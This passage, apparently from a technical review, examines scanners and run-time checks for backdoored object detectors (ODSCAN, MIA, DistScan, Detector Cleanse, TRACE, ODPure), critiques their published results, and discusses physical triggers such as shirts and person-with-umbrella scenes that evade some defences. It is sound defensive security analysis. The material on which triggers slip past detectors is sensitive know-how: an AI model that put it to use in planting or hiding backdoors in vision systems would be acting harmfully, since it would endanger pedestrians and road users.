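ODSCAN also changes which boxes count during the search. In an example from the paper, it uses all the candidate boxes for 20 rounds. For the next ten, it multiplies each box's error by that box's current probability for the target class, so boxes that hardly respond to the pattern stop influencing the search.

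In the last step, ODSCAN flags the model as backdoored if the reconstructed trigger succeeds on at least 60% of the images and the affected boxes have a confidence of at least 0.8. Cheng and colleagues added the confidence requirement because patches can also fool clean detectors more than half the time.

### ODSCAN's results on TrojAI models

The paper reports an average accuracy of 94% on 594 TrojAI models, 304 clean and 290 backdoored. But its abstract gives a total of 694, and the rates in its main comparison are consistent with only 265 models. In that comparison, ODSCAN caught 123 of 129 backdoored detectors (95%) and flagged 8 of 136 clean ones (6%).

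The scanner did worst on phantom objects, where it detected 87.5% of the backdoored models. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to complex triggers, which the random patches in the first step may not resemble closely enough to reveal the target class. Scanning a model took about seven minutes on average.

On TrojAI's hidden test models, ODSCAN had an AUROC of 0.926 in round 13, compared with 0.763 for the next best team. In round 10 it came second, with 0.951 to the winner's 0.963. Round 13 was harder, with four attack types and a wider range of datasets and model designs. These results are especially useful because the teams couldn't inspect the test models and tune their methods to them.

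### MIA: comparing the two stages of a detector

Module inconsistency analysis (MIA), which Zhang (2024) presents in *Towards Robust Object Detection*, compares the scores that a detector's two stages give each region, without reconstructing a trigger. If a trigger makes the detector miss a pedestrian, the first stage may still find a person-shaped region while the second classifies it as background.

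For region i, with first-stage score rᵢ and second-stage score pᵢ, the inconsistency is

sᵢ = |rᵢ − pᵢ|

A region scored 0.9 by the first stage and 0.05 by the second has an inconsistency of 0.85. MIA discards very small differences, averages the rest and flags the model if the average is above 0.58.

Zhang tested four two-stage designs, training clean and backdoored versions of each from five random starting points. The average inconsistency was 0.46 to 0.55 for the clean models and 0.61 to 0.72 for the backdoored ones. The threshold falls in the narrow gap between these ranges, but the averages don't show how many individual models it would misclassify.

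A more serious problem is that the published algorithm takes triggered images as input. Zhang describes a defender who has only clean images, but the experiment tested the backdoored models on images containing the trigger. A carmaker that already had such images would have little need for a scanner, because it could run the detector on them and see that it missed pedestrians.

MIA can also repair a detector by resetting the more inconsistent stage and retraining the model on clean images. For Faster R-CNN, the repair raised average precision, which combines correct and false detections, from 0.088 to 0.285 on triggered images but lowered it from 0.337 to 0.285 on clean ones. After repair, the clean and triggered results match to three decimal places in every reported measure for all four designs, which is surprising because even a harmless white patch normally changes a few detections.

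### DistScan: counting predictions on clean images

DistScan, which Wang and colleagues introduced in August 2026, uses the detector's predicted boxes before duplicate removal, some clean images and the number of objects of each class in the training data. It doesn't require triggered images or the model's parameters. It assumes that a clean detector's many tentative predictions roughly reflect how common each class was in training, and that poisoning causes a shift that can be detected without the trigger.

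The program counts the predictions for each class and divides by the total. This gives a distribution B, which it compares with the training distribution R using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JS(B, R) = ½ · Σ B_c · log₂(B_c / M_c) + ½ · Σ R_c · log₂(R_c / M_c)

The sums run over the classes c, and M = (B + R) / 2 is the average of the two distributions. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence ranges from 0, when B and R are identical, to 1, when they have no classes in common. DistScan flags the model if the divergence exceeds a threshold.

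Suppose the training data contained 50% people, 30% cars and 20% dogs. A clean model's predictions on clean images might be 48% people, 31% cars and 21% dogs, for a divergence of about 0.0003. A backdoor that turns objects into people might shift the predictions on clean images to 70%, 20% and 10%, for a divergence of about 0.032, roughly a hundred times larger.

Wang and colleagues found that attacks with a target class raised that class's share of the predictions, and an attack that made a particular class disappear lowered that class's share. Attacks that filled the scene with phantom objects or erased every object shifted the shares of many classes at once.

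### The test on 288 detectors

The main evaluation used 216 backdoored and 72 clean detectors, trained on COCO or on PASCAL VOC, a similar collection with 20 classes. Half were YOLOv5 models and half were Faster R-CNN. Each backdoored model had one of three scene-level attacks. Each test within the evaluation used 18 backdoored and 18 clean models.

The table shows accuracy, with VOC first and COCO second in each cell.

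| Scene-level attack | DistScan, YOLOv5 | DistScan, Faster R-CNN | MIA, Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom objects | 100% / 100% | 97% / 92% | 50% / 50% |
| Disappearance | 100% / 97% | 100% / 94% | 89% / 78% |
| Relabeling | 100% / 92% | 92% / 100% | 86% / 58% |

DistScan's average accuracy was 96.99%. ODSCAN flagged nothing and scored 50% throughout. DistScan's reported lead of 27 percentage points over the best applicable alternative, MIA, is for Faster R-CNN only, where DistScan averaged 95.8% and MIA 68.5%.

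The best threshold for one attack may not be the best for another. The same 18 clean YOLOv5 models trained on COCO were used in all three attack tests, but DistScan flagged one of them in the disappearance test and not in the other two. A single threshold would have flagged it in all three, so Wang and colleagues evidently chose a separate threshold for each attack. A carmaker wouldn't know which attack to expect, so it couldn't choose a threshold this way. The researchers also validated a way to set the threshold using only clean models, but the 96.99% figure comes from thresholds fitted to the pools of models being tested.

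Other settings also affect DistScan's accuracy, at least for Faster R-CNN. DistScan gives these models cropped pictures of single objects, ten per class. When it used whole images instead, its average accuracy on VOC fell from 96% to 68%. It also counts predictions with a confidence as low as 0.0005, a hundredth of the usual cutoff for reporting an object. Raising this threshold to 0.001 lowered its accuracy on COCO from 95% to 68%. YOLOv5 was much less sensitive to both choices. The comparisons that favored these settings used the same attacks and datasets as the main results, so accuracy on a new kind of two-stage detector could be lower.

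DistScan's AUROC was at least 0.91 in every setting. The evidence that it rarely flags clean models is weaker. Even when it flagged none of the 18 clean models, its true false positive rate could be as high as about 15%.

Wang and colleagues also tested 360 more models on VOC in 18 new settings, which included three additional attacks and two other detector designs, YOLOv8 and DETR. The mean AUROC was 0.87 for DistScan, 0.73 for MIA and 0.58 for ODSCAN. DistScan had the highest AUROC in every setting. MIA needs a two-stage detector, so its mean presumably covers only the three new attacks on Faster R-CNN.

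### Why ODSCAN succeeds in one test and fails in the other

Wang and colleagues say ODSCAN fails because it is designed for local triggers that turn one particular class into another. This explains the failure on phantom objects well, since that attack has no single target class for ODSCAN's first step to find.

The explanation is less convincing for relabeling, where there is a target class and every object is a victim. Cheng and colleagues argue that such an attack is ordinary misclassification applied to more objects. In their own test of three designs, with ten clean and ten backdoored models each, ODSCAN classified 95% to 100% of the models correctly for each design. The DistScan paper reports 50% for the same type of attack.

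The triggers are a more likely cause of ODSCAN's failure here than COCO's many classes, which can't be the whole explanation because ODSCAN caught 70 of the 72 backdoored TrojAI models trained on COCO. ODSCAN suits small polygon triggers, which were common in TrojAI. Wang and colleagues varied their triggers' pattern, size and position, and they report that ODSCAN couldn't recover a meaningful trigger even when they increased the optimization rounds from 30 to 100.

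The papers disagree about what ODSCAN can reconstruct. Wang and colleagues say it can reconstruct only patches of one solid color, so it fails on patterns such as chessboards. But as Cheng and colleagues describe it, ODSCAN optimizes a pattern within the patch, and in one test it reconstructed a picture of a traffic sign that worked as a trigger every time. They had given the scanner the correct target class, which made the task easier. Different settings or versions of the software might explain the disagreement.

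Results from the 18 further settings suggest that scene-level attacks are only part of the problem. The three new attacks affect individual objects, the kind ODSCAN is designed to detect. If the researchers tested them on all four designs, they account for 12 of the 18 settings, yet ODSCAN's mean AUROC was only 0.58. Because ODSCAN outputs only yes or no, its AUROC is the average of its detection rate and 1 minus its false positive rate. A scanner that caught 16% of the backdoored models and flagged no clean ones would score 0.58.

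Running DistScan on the TrojAI detectors would make the comparison fairer. TrojAI provides clean example images and statistics on each model's training data, which are most of what DistScan needs. DistScan's performance on these detectors would help show how much ODSCAN's high scores depend on the kind of trigger.

### Clean models with trigger-like weaknesses

TrojAI also found that clean models can have weaknesses that resemble backdoors. Reese and colleagues call them "natural Trojans" and attribute them to shortcuts in the training data. If most pictures of cows show grass, for example, a model may rely on the grass to recognize a cow. An attacker could exploit such a shortcut without tampering with the model.

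These weaknesses cause false alarms in scanners that look for working triggers. Some come from similar-looking traffic signs, which also misled Neural Cleanse. Cheng and colleagues found a patch that made a detector mistake one such sign for another 60% of the time. In a small comparison, five patches found on clean models produced an average confidence of 0.8, while five reconstructed triggers on backdoored models averaged over 0.95. ODSCAN's confidence threshold is also 0.8, so that condition alone would not rule out many of the natural patches.

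Most downloaded models are probably clean, so ODSCAN's false positive rate of 6% could still produce more false alarms than correct ones. If one detector in a hundred had a backdoor, a scan of 10,000 would flag about 95 of the 100 backdoored models and about 580 clean ones, so only one flagged model in seven would have a backdoor.

Alarms caused by natural weaknesses may still be useful. If a printed patch makes a detector overlook pedestrians, a carmaker should want to know, even if nobody planted the weakness. But Cheng and colleagues suggest that natural patches may matter less on the road, where an attack may have to work continuously for some time. Such an alarm could therefore be a reason to test the model further, but not to accuse its supplier.

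Using worn objects as triggers could make it harder to tell planted backdoors from natural weaknesses. Many ordinary accessories activated the bandana backdoor in the face experiment, so a planted backdoor, like a natural weakness, can depend on a broad visual feature. A fixed patch might imitate such a feature only some of the time, so a threshold strict enough to reject natural weaknesses could also reject the planted backdoor.

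DistScan doesn't search for patches, so a natural patch shouldn't directly cause a false alarm. A false alarm could occur, for example, if a supplier gives the wrong class counts or trains the model on rare classes more often than the counts suggest.

### What the published rates leave unknown about real objects

In most of these tests, a program put the trigger into existing images:

| Scanner | How the trigger got into the images | Effects tested |
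|---|---|---|
| Django | Stamped polygons with different colors and textures | Relabeling, disappearance |
| ODSCAN | Mostly stamped polygons; pairs of objects in synthetic scenes in one test | Relabeling, disappearance, phantoms, shifted boxes |
| MIA | White patch at the object's center, a tenth of its width and height | Disappearance |
| DistScan | Inserted patterns of varying size and position | Relabeling, disappearance, phantoms |

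None of these detection rates is a measurement on triggers that someone photographed in a real scene.

The closest case is ODSCAN's test with pairs of objects. The attacker changed only the images' annotations, so that a traffic light and a sign appearing together, for example, acted as the trigger. ODSCAN classified at least 95% of these models correctly. It could reconstruct a patch resembling one of the objects, which suggests that a trigger doesn't have to be a stamped polygon. But the images came from TrojAI's synthetic traffic-sign dataset, and the signs in them are rigid and have standard designs, unlike a T-shirt that creases as its wearer walks.

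A shirt used as a trigger could also exceed ODSCAN's size limit. In a picture 300 pixels wide, ODSCAN normally searches with a square 15 to 30 pixels wide, and a shirt on a nearby pedestrian can easily be wider. ODSCAN could still find the backdoor if a small part of the shirt's design were enough to activate it. Otherwise the search would fail even if the shirt looked identical in every photograph.

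However, a real object may remove one difficulty ODSCAN was built to overcome, which is that an attacker who stamps a triangle on images can train the model to ignore every slightly different triangle. A backdoor triggered by a shirt can't be that precise, because it must work from different distances and angles. More patterns might therefore activate it, and the search would need to find only one of them.

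The published form of MIA would need photographs of the shirt. DistScan is the most promising in principle because it doesn't have to imitate or recognize the trigger. Deleting the boxes around people in the shirt might also make the model predict "person" less often on ordinary images. Whether DistScan could detect that change probably depends on how many boxes the attacker deletes and how narrowly the model learns the rule. Wang and colleagues kept only backdoors that almost completely ruined detection on triggered images, so their results don't cover weaker backdoors, and physical triggers often work less reliably than the ones they kept.

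If annotators accidentally miss many pedestrians, a clean model may also predict too few people, and DistScan might flag it. A researcher could test this with three sets of detectors trained on the same street photographs, some of which show people in the shirt. The first set would use correct annotations, the second would use annotations without the boxes around people wearing the shirt, and the third would use annotations without the same number of boxes around randomly chosen people. If DistScan flagged the last two sets equally often, it would be detecting missing annotations in general, not the backdoor.

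## Checking images while an object detector is running

If a backdoored detector passes every scan, its owner can still check each picture as it arrives from the camera. A company that uses a detector through an online service may have no other option, because it can send pictures and read the results but can't examine the model or its training data.

Run-time checks for classifiers, such as STRIP, measure how consistently the model predicts one label. But an object detector's output may contain no trace of the attack, because a trigger that makes the detector miss a pedestrian leaves no box to examine. Detector Cleanse, from the BadDet paper, and TRACE, presented at CVPR 2025, try to solve this problem.

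### How Detector Cleanse tests each box

Chan and colleagues first adapted STRIP to Faster R-CNN by averaging the entropy over all predicted boxes. At a false positive rate of 5%, it missed at least 30% of the triggered images in each of their four attacks. One odd box among many normal ones probably has little effect on such an average. Their own method, Detector Cleanse, judges every box separately:

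1. It collects 100 samples from the boxes of clean objects. These can come from a different dataset than the one used for training.
2. It blends each sample into a small region of the predicted box.
3. It runs the detector on the blends and averages the entropy of the class probabilities for that box.
4. It flags the image if any box's average lies outside the interval from m − Δ to m + Δ.

Here m is the mean entropy of clean boxes, and Δ is about two standard deviations. Chan and colleagues estimated a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.15, which gives an interval from 0.25 to 0.85. The entropy of a phantom pedestrian's box should fall below this interval, because the trigger keeps the probability of "person" high whatever the program blends in. The entropy for a pedestrian hidden by a trigger should fall above it, because the trigger lowers the probability of "person" and leaves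 no class clearly most probable. Detecting hidden pedestrians requires access to boxes that a detector normally discards for low confidence. The hidden people in these tests had an average confidence below 0.22.

The test used 500 clean images and 500 with a half-transparent chessboard pattern pasted in as the trigger. With Δ set to 0.3, accuracy was 91% for phantom objects, 89% for relabeling single objects, 87% for disappearance and 83% for relabeling everything in the picture.

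The published error rates are harder to interpret. For phantom objects, they are 4.1% for missed triggers and 4.9% for false alarms, which add up to 100% with the accuracy. The figures for disappearance and for relabeling single objects also add up to 100%. With equal numbers of clean and triggered images, that is possible only if both error rates are shares of all 1,000 images. In that case, Detector Cleanse missed 8% to 15% of the triggered images and flagged about 10% of the clean ones, twice the published rates. If the rates are instead shares of the triggered and clean images separately, they are right and the accuracy should be higher.

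### What Detector Cleanse assumes about the attack

The published rule for Detector Cleanse uses one interval to check for both low and high entropy, and the defender can set that interval using only clean images. Zhang and colleagues, who developed TRACE, object that the method requires full knowledge of the attack, because low entropy reveals some attacks and high entropy reveals others. But according to *Supplementary Material for "Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models"* (2025), they used a single interval, from 0.25 to 0.85, when they tested Detector Cleanse.

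In Detector Cleanse, Chan and colleagues assume that the trigger is small, has one strong pattern that doesn't depend on the image, and keeps working after the blending. A T-shirt is not small, and its appearance changes as the wearer moves. If a blend covers the part of the shirt that the detector relies on, the entropy may look normal.

### TRACE, first step: changing the background

TRACE is based on the observation that detectors use an object's surroundings as well as the object itself. Zhang and colleagues cut a person, a dog and a trigger (a pattern the detectors had learned to report as a person) out of pictures and pasted them onto ten different backgrounds. On all three detectors, confidence in the trigger hardly changed, while confidence in the real person and the dog varied with the background.

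Cutting out every object would take too long in practice, so TRACE blends a background into the whole picture:

xⱼ = (1 − α)·x + α·δⱼ

The incoming picture is x, δⱼ is the j-th background, and α is its opacity, 0.15 in the published example. The program does this with b different backgrounds and records the detector's confidence sⱼ in each object's class. The first measure is the variance of these values:

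V_B(o) = Var(s₁, s₂, …, s_b)

A low variance is suspicious. In the example, which used 50 backgrounds, the trigger's variance was 0.008. Zhang and colleagues first defined the measure as the largest difference between any two backgrounds, but switched to the variance because an object may occasionally become undetectable even without an attack.

STRIP lays a second picture over the original, which may make real objects fade. They should fade less here because the second picture is only 15% opaque, so a trigger that someone is wearing is more likely to stay visible enough for STRIP to detect it.

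### Why stop signs need their own filter

The detector's confidence in a stop sign also stays steady against any background, because nearly all stop signs have the same shape and color. Zhang and colleagues call objects like this "natural backdoor objects". Without a correction for them, TRACE would treat an image of an ordinary junction with a stop sign as an attack.

To exclude them, the program compares each detected object with one reference picture of its predicted class, found online. It uses the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. If the SSIM is above 0.1, the program leaves the object out. The score for the whole image is then the smallest variance among the remaining objects:

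V_B(x) = min V_B(o), over all objects o with SSIM ≤ 0.1

The filter can't detect triggers by itself because most clean objects score as low as triggers do. Two pictures of dogs, for example, may have little in common. Only standardized objects resemble their reference pictures closely enough for the filter to remove them.

On a real street, a stop sign seen from the side or half hidden by a branch might fall below the limit and cause a false alarm. Crowded scenes could also be a problem, since one object with unusually steady confidence is enough to flag the whole image.

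### TRACE, second step: moving a stop sign around the picture

The background test can't reveal a trigger that makes objects disappear, because an undetected object has no confidence to measure. TRACE instead pastes a stop sign into the picture at many points and checks where the detector fails to recognize it. Stop signs work because the detector's confidence in them stays steady wherever they are placed, although that same steadiness causes problems in the first step. A car or a surfboard wouldn't work, because the detector's confidence in it depends on its position even in a clean picture.

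In a picture with a disappearance trigger in the center, the detector recognized the sign when it was near the edges. Its confidence fell when the sign was close to the trigger and recovered once the sign covered the trigger completely. Zhang and colleagues call this the "island effect".

At each point p, the program adds up two signs of trouble:

d(p) = |∇²s(p)| + ‖[r(p + Δp) − r(p)]₊‖₁

The first term measures how abruptly the stop sign's confidence s changes from one place to the next. If the confidence at three neighboring points along a line were 0.94, 0.30 and 0.93, the term for the middle point would be |0.94 − 2·0.30 + 0.93|, or 1.27. For a clean picture with values of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.95, it would be 0.02.

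In the second term, r stands for all of the detector's results, and the plus symbol means that only increases count. This term becomes large when moving the sign makes the detector find something new, such as a pedestrian it missed until the sign covered the trigger.

Sliding the sign over every position would take too many runs of the detector. The program instead pastes signs at k random points that don't overlap, runs the detector once, and repeats this f times. The second measure is the variance over all the points:

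V_F(x) = Var(d(p₁), d(p₂), …, d(p_{f·k}))

This time, a high value is suspicious.

### The combined score

TRACE combines the two measures into one score:

Trace(x) = σ(V_F(x)) − σ(V_B(x)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

TRACE flags the image if the score is above a threshold γ. Since σ always rises with t, setting γ to 0 flags every image for which V_F is larger than V_B. Zhang and colleagues report that this setting, which needs no tuning, gives a better average F1 score than Detector Cleanse with its best thresholds. They also found that leaving out either step or the stop-sign filter made TRACE less accurate against two relabeling attacks.

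The two measures don't have equal influence. Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so its variance can't exceed 0.25, and σ(V_B) stays between 0.50 and 0.56. The stop-sign measure has no such limit. A strong island effect can outweigh anything the background test finds, while a phantom object has to be detected from a small change in σ(V_B).

### Results on 42 backdoored detectors

Zhang and colleagues tested TRACE against seven attacks on YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and the transformer-based detector DETR. They report an average F1 score of 0.880 and an average AUROC of 0.897 over 42 backdoored models. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the detection rate for triggered images and the share of flagged images that contain a trigger.

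The table shows the AUROC averaged over the seven attacks.

| Images and detector | TRACE | Detector Cleanse | TeCo | STRIP | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, YOLOv5 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| COCO, DETR | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| VOC, YOLOv5 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| VOC, DETR | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
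| Traffic signs, YOLOv5 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

The six settings average about 0.87 for AUROC and 0.85 for F1, slightly below the figures in the text. The paper's conclusion also mentions 63 models instead of 42. Seven attacks on each of the six combinations in the table make 42 models, while using all nine possible combinations would make 63.

TRACE leads by a wide margin in every setting, but the comparison may be unfair to its rivals. Detector Cleanse had an average F1 score between 0.64 and 0.68. If half the test images contained a trigger, flagging every image would score 0.67. Its inventors reported an accuracy of 83% to 91% for Detector Cleanse. Zhang and colleagues had no official code for the method and wrote their own version, which may explain part of the difference.

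Unlike the original, the version of STRIP tested here blends pictures with random noise instead of clean images and averages the entropy over all boxes. TeCo originally records how much damage it takes to change a label, but here it measures how much the predicted probabilities vary over 75 damaged copies. The near-chance scores therefore apply to these adaptations, and other adaptations of the same ideas might work better.

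An attacker who trains a detector specifically to evade TRACE can weaken it, Zhang and colleagues found, at some cost in attack success.

### Two ordinary objects as the trigger

Six of the seven attacks use an inserted pattern. The seventh, the clean-image backdoor (CIB), is triggered when two ordinary objects, such as a person and an umbrella, appear in the same picture. The attacker changes only the annotations. The version tested makes an object disappear.

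The COCO and VOC pictures are ordinary photographs, so both objects were in front of the camera and look different in every picture. This makes CIB the only physical trigger in the comparison, although nobody staged the scenes for an attack. The descriptions of the seven attacks in the *Supplementary Material* mention no object that the researchers photographed or filmed themselves.

The table compares CIB with a pasted patch that also makes objects disappear. All figures are AUROC.

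| Images and detector | TRACE, pasted patch | TRACE, two objects | SCALE-UP, two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, YOLOv5 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| COCO, DETR | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| VOC, YOLOv5 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| VOC, DETR | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.35 |

On the synthetic traffic signs, TRACE scored 0.85 against the two-object trigger. In all six settings, its score against this trigger was below its average across the seven attacks.

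Suppose the scores of clean and triggered images follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the defender accepts a false positive rate of 5%. The drop in AUROC from 0.90 to 0.77 then roughly halves the share of triggered images the defender catches, from about 57% to about 27%.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the drop and attribute it to the two objects being normal parts of a scene as well as a trigger. The detector's confidence in a person or an umbrella is not unusually steady, so the background test has no such signal to find. No compact patch suppresses everything around it either, so there may be no obvious "island" for the stop sign to land on. But if the stop sign covers the umbrella, the hidden person may reappear, which could explain why TRACE still does clearly better than chance.

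SCALE-UP's scores are more surprising because they are well below chance, meaning it usually rated clean images as more suspicious than triggered ones. SCALE-UP relies on triggers surviving when an image is brightened. If the detector has to recognize two ordinary objects for the backdoor to work, brightening may disable the trigger at levels that don't yet affect other detections. Reversing the score would turn 0.33 into 0.67, but a defender who has never seen the attack wouldn't know to do that.

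Differences between the scenes may also account for part of these scores. A patch can go into the same photograph that serves as the clean example, but a clean picture in this test can't contain both trigger objects, so the clean and triggered pictures differ in content. Running the same pictures through a detector without a backdoor would show how much this affects the scores.

These results suggest that steady confidence is mostly a sign of artificial patterns. A trigger made of ordinary features depends on the rest of the scene, as clean objects do, so disturbing the image may affect both similarly. A printed T-shirt probably falls in between, since its design is fixed but its shape and lighting vary.

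### A person under an umbrella

Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) tested a trigger that depends on the relative position of two objects in *CIS-BA*. When a person holds an umbrella overhead, the backdoor causes the detector to either mislabel the person or miss them. It shouldn't activate when the same person and umbrella are side by side.

Detector Cleanse flagged five of 30 triggered samples (16.7%) when the attack relabeled the person and one of 30 (3.3%) when it hid the person. Detection remained poor with narrower intervals and more blends. The false positive rate was not reported. If it was 10%, flagging images at random at that rate would have caught about three of 30, so neither result would be clearly different from chance.

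Zhao and colleagues explain that blending in parts of other objects breaks the relation between the person and the umbrella, so the backdoor stops working and the entropy looks normal. STRIP has a similar weakness with triggers that depend on who is wearing them. When the backdoor makes the detector miss the person, there may also be no bounding box left to test.

The paper claims that the attack evades two more defenses, but it gives no detection rate for either. For saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influence the result, it shows examples without a suspicious bright spot. For the scanner Django, it offers only a plausible argument that a search for a small, fixed pattern can't find a spatial relation.

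The same researchers filmed nine videos of people with umbrellas, varying the light, distance and viewing angle. On average, attacks on a single object succeeded in more than 95% of the relevant frames. They didn't test TRACE. Running it on these videos would show how often it detects a filmed trigger.

*Phantom* (2026) describes a backdoor that activates when two ordinary objects overlap in the picture, and demonstrates it outdoors with pedestrians and cars. It proposes two defenses: retraining the detector with extra examples of the affected classes, and adding a separate program that looks for irregular boxes and scores. Both focus on the trigger, victim and target classes, which a defender normally doesn't know. The paper reports no detection rates for either defense.

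### The cost of repeated queries

Every method here has to run the detector many times to check one image. TRACE's recommended settings, 30 backgrounds and 50 rounds of stop signs, require 80 extra runs. If each run takes 10 milliseconds and they happen one after another, the check takes 0.8 seconds, during which a car traveling at 50 km/h covers 11 meters. Checking every frame from a camera that records 30 frames a second would require 2,430 runs a second, including the original run on each frame.

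Detector Cleanse makes 100 blends for each box, so a picture with eight boxes needs 800. Altering all eight boxes in the same copy would reduce this to 100, but the changes might affect one another. SCALE-UP needs only five brightened copies, but it had the lowest scores in the comparison.

The runs are independent, so a system with enough processors could do many at once. Zhang and colleagues still list the added time as a limitation of TRACE. A one-second delay would be acceptable for a camera that unlocks a door but too long for an emergency brake.

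Checking only some of the frames would save time. At 30 frames per second, someone in view for two seconds appears in 60 frames, so checking one frame in 30 still gives two chances to detect the trigger. But if TRACE misses the trigger once, it may well miss it again a second later, because the scene will hardly have changed.

False alarms also become more frequent with video. At a false positive rate of 5%, checking every frame from a camera that records 30 frames a second would produce 90 false alarms a minute. The car would then need a way to operate without the flagged frames. If it discards them all, an attacker who stays in view can still leave it without usable images.

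Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *ODPure*, try to clean pictures rather than discard them. Their program makes 45 damaged copies of each picture, using 15 kinds of damage at three strengths. It repairs the copies with an image-generation model, runs the detector on each one, and keeps the objects that the detector finds consistently across the copies. The idea is that ordinary objects survive damage and repair more reliably than triggers do.

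The method takes about 15 seconds per picture on one graphics card, and the car travels more than 200 meters in that time. For now, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for checks that can wait, such as safety audits and cleaning datasets. They expect faster image-generation models to shorten the delay.

Using this defense against physical triggers has obstacles besides speed. The trigger that the paper calls "physical-world" is a small picture of a Poké Ball, the ball from Pokémon, which a program pastes into the image at half opacity. In the attacks that create phantom objects, all the triggers were 15 pixels wide. After cleaning, the chessboard trigger never worked, but the Poké Ball still worked 7% to 29% of the time and a plain white square 37% to 57%.

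A real umbrella could be even harder to remove, because the image-generation model has learned what ordinary photographs look like and would probably restore the umbrella along with the rest of the scene.
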